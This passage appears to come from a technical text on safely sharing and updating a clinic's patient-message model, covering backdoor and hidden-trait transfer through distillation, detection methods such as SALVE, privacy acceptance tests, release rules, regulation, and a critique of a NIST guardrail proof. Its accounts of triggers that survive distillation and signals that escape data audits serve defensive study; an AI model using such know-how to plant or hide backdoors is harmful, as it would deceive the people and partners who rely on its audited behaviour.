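A backdoor is harder to pass on through distillation than a general preference, because it hardly affects the teacher's outputs unless the trigger is present. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse at least 99% of requests containing a trigger. They then trained students on the teacher's text or on its probabilities, using either number sequences or ordinary instructions. The table shows how often the students refused requests with the trigger.

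| Student | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

These figures are for the trigger that transferred best, which combined common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) explains that such triggers work because their separate words often appear in ordinary text, where they shift the teacher's probabilities slightly, even though the full combination is rare. Ordinary backdoors did not transfer reliably.

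Training a student model only on a teacher's text reduces but may not eliminate the risk that the student picks up the teacher's hidden behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities over number sequences answered in French 23.5% of the time when a request contained a woman's name, and never when it contained a man's name. With a different teacher, they also passed on this backdoor by training a student on the text of 4.5 million sequences alone.

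When a partner copies a model or an add-on module, any backdoor in the file comes with it in full. Merging is less predictable. If a partner averages two models that started from the same weights, it halves each model's changes:

$$W=W_0+\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)$$

A backdoor may or may not keep working with only half of the change, and results for the two original models don't show which. The partner should therefore measure the attack success rate on the merged model. It should also measure the rate after adding a module, because a module can behave differently alongside others.

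### An acceptance test for a partner clinic

Soltoggio and colleagues propose that systems test and validate knowledge from others before using it, and perhaps accept it only from a trusted group. They warn that once knowledge has spread, removing it from some systems, or even shutting those systems down, may not be enough, and that unlearning it may be difficult. Their paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't specify a test, but a partner clinic could build one from the measurements above.

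Suppose the partner wants to train its receptionists' assistant on 10,000 replies written by the clinic's assistant. The partner trains one copy of its current assistant on those replies, and a control copy on replies that a model it already trusts gave to the same requests. The thresholds here are invented.

| What to check | Test | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit on the partner's own task | Compare the new copy with the current assistant on 1,000 of the partner's requests | Accuracy rises by at least 2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation |
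| Records revealed | The clinic distils a student from its canary-trained test copy in the same way and attacks it | No canary recovered, and a true positive rate of at most 2% at a 1% false positive rate |
| Behaviour outside the task | Compare the new copy with the control on 800 everyday prompts, on refusals and on known triggers | No unexplained difference that appears again in a second test |
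| Recipients | Log the file's fingerprint, its source, the date, everyone who received it and every model made from it | No gaps in the log |

**Benefit.** The partner should use requests that the clinic has never had. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from a science test called GPQA, then trained a small student on the teacher's replies to unrelated instructions. The student scored 31.3% on GPQA, while a student whose teacher had not been trained on GPQA scored 26.3%. The difference was only about ten questions, but the first student had never been trained on the test questions, so searching its training data for copies of them would have found nothing.

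The partner cannot run this test alone because it doesn't know which messages the clinic used, so it should ask the clinic for the results and the method. If the partner sends gradients, examples or a model back to the clinic, it becomes a sender too and has to run the same test for its own patients.

**Behaviour.** Suppose 24 of the new copy's 800 answers recommend a particular private insurer, compared with 8 of the control's. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But if the partner compared 50 kinds of behaviour, the chance of at least one such false alarm could reach 18%. The partner should therefore repeat the comparison with new prompts. It should also train another pair of copies on newly generated replies, because Nief and colleagues found that random choices in generating the data mattered much more than those in training.

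The prompts should include ordinary requests as well as direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen", their own name, when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday requests. The partner should use the system prompt that its receptionists will use, since a trait may appear under one prompt but not another.

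**Recipients.** If the clinic has five partners and each passes a model on to three others, 20 organisations hold a model derived from the clinic's. If each of the 15 new recipients does the same, the total rises to 65, and the clinic deals directly with only five of them. The clinic can require partners to report each transfer. It can also practise a recall once a year and count how many recipients confirm deletion within a week.

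### Traits nobody thought to test

The partner would notice a preference for an insurer only if somebody thought to count insurers, which is a limitation of behavioural tests. Reading the data may not help either, since Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard audits of training data would miss the hidden signal.

Hu and colleagues offer a partial answer with a method called SALVE, which looks for a trait without being told what to look for. Suppose a teacher with a hidden instruction $s^*$ wrote the data. The expected loss of the original model, when it receives some other instruction $s$, is

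$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr)$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. It is zero when $s=s^*$, so the hidden instruction is the one that best explains the data. SALVE searches for it in three steps:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and train a list of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt, so that the model predicts the data as well as possible.
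2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words.
3. Build the wording up sentence by sentence, keeping the drafts that give the lowest loss on the data.

SALVE recovered prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Several other search methods never found the right animal. SALVE also worked on data that had barely changed the student's behaviour. Two Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning after standard training, but acquired the traits when the researchers changed the training method. A partner that tested only its student could therefore accept data that would pass on unwanted traits when it next changed its training method.

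Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data they had built to carry a trait. The recovered prompts can contain invented details, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect in the data. The method also needs the training data, so a partner that receives only a file of weights can't use it. Hadley and Gultepe found another possible signal in the gradients that the data produce. These gradients correlated with the direction in the teacher's internal activations that the researchers had used to create the trait, but a partner usually would not know that direction.

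Comparing the model with the control copy can also reveal changes that nobody predicted. The partner can run both copies on thousands of varied prompts, measure how much their output probabilities differ on each, and have staff read the answers to the prompts where they differ most. This doesn't require a list of traits to test for, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the prompts.

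If the partner needs only urgency labels, it can reduce the remaining risk by accepting those instead of free text or probabilities, and by using them to train a model with a different base. Each "urgent" or "non-urgent" label carries at most one bit, so 10,000 labels can carry far less information about a hidden trait than 10,000 written replies.

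## Deciding whether an updated model can be released

After testing an update, the clinic has to use results in different units, such as accuracy, recovered canaries and attack success rates, to decide whether to send the new version to its partners. The clinic can replace a version that sorts messages badly, but it can't undo the release of one that reveals something about a patient, because partners may keep their copies. It therefore has to finish the privacy tests before any partner receives the file.

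### The order of work

The clinic should start with quick checks that could make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the training data included messages from a patient who had objected, the clinic has no reason to spend a week testing attacks on the model.

| When | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Every update, before training | Remove messages covered by deletion requests or objections, screen for poisoned messages, and log the source of each message |
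| Every update, before release | Measure accuracy for each task and patient group, run the membership and canary tests, search for copies of the replay buffer, and try both saved and newly built attacks |
| Every three months | Try to revive old canaries by fine-tuning, measure how long a planted trigger survives, and audit any claimed ε |
| After a major change | Run all the tests, and review the retention rules and thresholds |

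Major changes include a new base model, different training settings, a larger replay buffer, a new source of messages, a new use for the model, and a partner with a new kind of access. A stronger published attack should also trigger a full reassessment, even if the clinic has changed nothing.

Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends recording, for each test, the changes that require a rerun, the expected behaviour, the evidence that would decide the result, the versions tested and the person responsible for repairs. One of Kota's tests would suit the clinic's rule on objections. The clinic would send two equivalent messages from an invented patient, one just before the patient objects to training and one just after. Because a confirmation on the patient's screen is weak evidence that the objection took effect, the clinic would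 then check the training logs, exports and backups to see where each message went.

### An assessment of the seventh update

The clinic's seventh update produces version 8. The invented results below compare it with version 7, which partners already have, and with the original model.

| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 7 | Version 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | At least 0.85, and at most 0.03 below version 1 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Pass |
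| Lowest accuracy for any patient group | At least 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | Pass |
| Training messages identified at a 1% false positive rate | At most 2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.1% | **Fail** |
| Canaries recovered, out of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Breaches of the replay buffer rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Correct guesses about 200 invented patients after deletion | At most 114 | – | 103 | 98 | Pass |
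| Urgent messages marked non-urgent when they contain a known trigger | At most 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% | Pass |
| Messages handled safely under new attacks | No significant fall from version 7, and at most 3 points below version 1 | 81.5% | 80.0% | 79.6% | Pass |

The membership attack identified 62 of 2,000 training messages, or 3.1%. The plausible range for the true rate is about 2.4% to 4.0%, so sampling error does not explain the failure. The cause was the messages from the new patient app, which this update was the first to include. The attack identified 44 of those 300 messages but only 18 of the other 1,700. It also flagged 3 of 300 app messages that the clinic had kept out of training, which matches the expected 1%, so the attack was detecting whether app messages had been used in training and not just their style.

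The clinic decides to repair the update. Partners have not received version 8, so they need no rollback and keep version 7, which met every limit. The clinic reruns the seventh update from version 7 without the 300 app messages. It saves those messages for a later update, when it will have enough app messages to make each one harder to detect. Until then, receptionists read messages from the app themselves, because the model has not learned to sort them.

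The clinic could use version 8 internally in the meantime, since the rule it broke restricts only what partners can learn. But the next update must start from the repaired version, because one that started from version 8 would give partners traces of the app messages a month later.

The clinic has to rerun every test on the repaired version, because retraining may have changed results that were previously fine. It should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose it accepts a version only if the whole plausible range for the identification rate is below 2%, which requires that no more than 27 of 2,000 messages are identified. A version with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass by luck about 2% of the time. If the clinic trained 20 such versions with different random seeds, there would be a roughly 30% chance that at least one would pass.

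Results close to a limit need a separate rule. If the attack had identified 36 messages, or 1.8%, the range would have been about 1.3% to 2.5%. The clinic should treat that result as inconclusive and repeat the update on test copies to gather more evidence.

If the clinic discovers a problem only after release, the right response depends on the type of failure. If version 8 were marking messages about chest pain as non-urgent, going back to version 7 would stop the harm immediately. If version 8 were revealing whose data it was trained on, going back would protect patients only from people who didn't yet have the version 8 file. The clinic should still ask partners to delete the file, but assume that some of the information has already leaked.

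### When goals conflict

An update can fail because fixing one problem has made another worse.

**Robustness and membership.** Adversarial training uses many altered versions of each training example, which can increase that example's influence on the model. In 2019, Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found that such defences increased the advantage of membership attacks by up to 4.5 times. Xiao Li and colleagues later used an attack that measures how strongly a model has memorised each record, and found that stronger robustness did not necessarily increase leakage. Because strengthening a defence may still increase leakage, the clinic should rerun its membership test whenever it does so.

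In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples. For instance, a model that classified faces by gender became much less accurate on darker-skinned faces than on lighter-skinned ones.

To see why this happens, suppose 20 of the 2,500 messages in the clinic's update are about one rare disease and 1,000 are about prescriptions. A batch of 50 then contains an average of 0.4 messages about the disease and 20 about prescriptions. Because each message's gradient is clipped to length $C$, the disease messages can push the weights by at most $0.4C$ per batch on average, and the prescription messages by at most $20C$. If the noise has a standard deviation of $C$, it is larger than the limit for the disease messages and much smaller than the limit for the prescription messages.

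The damage would barely change average accuracy. If 1% of test messages are about rare diseases and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, the average drops by only 0.4 percentage points. The assessment therefore has a separate limit for the worst-served group.

Replay preserves old skills by training the clinic's model on the same patients' messages again, up to 39 times each. If the clinic replaced the replay buffer every three months, the maximum would fall to 12, but 2,000 patients' messages would go through the buffer in a year instead of 500. The clinic has to decide whether to expose more patients in order to expose each one less. It can measure the size of both effects, but measurements can't determine which choice is fairer.

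### Weighted scores

One way to settle such conflicts is to give each measure a weight and add up the results. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues did this for continual learning. They scaled seven criteria, including accuracy, remembering, model size, storage of examples and computing cost, to values $c_i$ between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and combined them:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_i w_i c_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

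The score was tested on CIFAR-100, with ten new classes added at a time. In the table, "naive" training means continuing to train on the new data, while "cumulative" training means starting again each time with all the data so far.

| Method | Accuracy | Storage of examples | Score, equal weights | Score, second weighting | Score, third weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.514 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
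| Cumulative training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.537 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.489 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Distillation | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.603 |

With equal weights, naive training narrowly beats cumulative training despite having about half its accuracy, because it saves no examples and needs less computation. The other two weightings both give accuracy 40% and storage 20%, but the second puts more weight on remembering and the third on computation. Under both, cumulative training beats naive training, and elastic weight consolidation rises from below these two methods to above them. Distillation comes first under all three weightings, which is better evidence in its favour than any single score.

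A weighted score is useful for ranking methods, such as 30 ways of training a model, and the weights make the priorities visible to anyone who wants to dispute them. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the score as optional and consider it most meaningful when a community agrees on the criteria, or when the weights for a particular use are clear.

Adding up test results lets good ones compensate for an unacceptable one. If the clinic gave one point for each test passed, version 8 would score seven out of eight, or 88%. A version that let partners identify every patient would get the same score if it passed the other seven tests. Averages can also hide problems within a single measure. Kudithipudi and colleagues point out that mean accuracy can't distinguish a system that learns only its first task from one that learns its last task and forgets the rest. They say critical applications need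 measures of worst-case performance.

The clinic can avoid this by applying its limits first and using weights only to choose among versions that meet all of them. A version that leaks too much is then rejected, however accurate it is.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the clinic allows each version to be at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the one before. After 12 updates, accuracy could fall by 6 points, from 91% to 85%, without any version breaking this rule.

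A statistical test might not catch the individual steps either. If the clinic uses the same 2,000 test messages each time and 4% of the results change between versions, chance typically moves accuracy by about 0.45 points, so a real loss of 0.5 points would be hard to tell from chance. Comparing the first and last versions directly would easily reveal the 6-point fall.

The clinic therefore has to compare each version with both a fixed baseline and its predecessor. The comparison with the predecessor can catch a sudden loss of 2.5 points that stays within the 3-point limit against version 1. If the clinic made the latest version its new baseline every January, it could lose 3 points a year indefinitely, so an absolute minimum such as 0.85 is also useful. It should keep the original test messages for the comparison with version 1 and add new ones for subjects that didn't exist when it built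 that version.

Membership leakage adds up across versions even if no version leaks more than the last. At the permitted rate of 2%, a partner could correctly flag 480 new messages in a year. If the results are independent from month to month, a patient who writes once a month has about a 22% chance that the partner will correctly flag at least one message. Random guessing at the same false positive rate would give about 11%. Later improvements don't reduce this total, since partners may keep old versions. The clinic needs a yearly limit on membership leakage for each patient, like the cap on total ε, and should stop training on a patient's messages once they reach it.

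### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators face a similar problem when a company wants to keep updating an approved product. Approving every update separately would be slow, but approving only the first version would leave later ones unchecked.

**United States.** Software that sorts patients' messages by urgency may count as a medical device, depending on what it does. A law passed in December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise planned changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Unlike the law, the guidance is not legally binding.

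A plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can cover both manual and automatic updates. A change that follows the authorised plan doesn't need a new submission. The FDA treats a failure to meet the plan's performance criteria as a deviation, and a significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission. If the clinic's plan included the 2% membership limit, releasing version 8 would be a deviation.

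Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that each is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the law also requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes under that plan, which guards against one kind of drift.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which calls for blocking changes that fail preset criteria, comparing the updated version with the unchanged one, and continuing to monitor cumulative changes. The changes must stay within the product's original purpose, so the clinic couldn't use a plan for message sorting to start predicting missed appointments. The document isn't a regulation, and some countries don't accept these plans. It focuses on safety and effectiveness and mentions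 cybersecurity only briefly, so the clinic would have to add its own privacy limits.

The US rules may develop further. In August, the FDA (2026) sought comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. Taylor (2026) reported in October that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

**European Union.** The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

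The Act also requires providers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later training data. This could happen at the clinic if receptionists accepted the model's urgency labels without checking them and the clinic then trained the model on those labels. High-risk systems must be appropriately protected against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A partner that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the legal duties of its provider.

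These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives both dates. The postponement does not affect the GDPR, which already applies to the clinic's patient data.

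### The NIST proof and continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof in support of monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system will answer. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Choose a number $n$ and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt $x$: "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits." There are only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some prompts.
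2. Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could verify the statement for one of them. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, then outputs that prompt.
3. This program consists of fixed instructions and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. If $n$ is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020.
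4. A program of about 10,020 bits has therefore produced a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any such statement when $n$ is large enough.

The argument shows that any given checker will be unable to prove some true statements about forbidden prompts. It does not establish Vassilev's broader conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. A proof of the broader conclusion would need to include a condition on how useful the system must remain.

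Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. With such a limit, a large enough $n$ makes the statement false for every prompt, because a program can contain the text of the prompt. Vassilev counts this as satisfying the theorem because the checker can't verify the statement, but failing to verify a false statement is not a weakness.

NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. Experiments support this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which attackers eventually got past the defences of almost every AI agent, although only a small share of their attempts succeeded. Kim and Lee's tests on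 image classifiers also showed that attacks built for an old version of a model can miss weaknesses in the new one.

The proof does not establish how often the clinic should update, how many successful attacks remain or how much effort it would take to find one. It also concerns prompts, but a partner with the clinic's model file can run a membership attack on it without getting past a guardrail. Adding a rule to the filter in front of the receptionists' assistant doesn't change the weights, but retraining the assistant to resist a new attack gives the clinic another version to assess.
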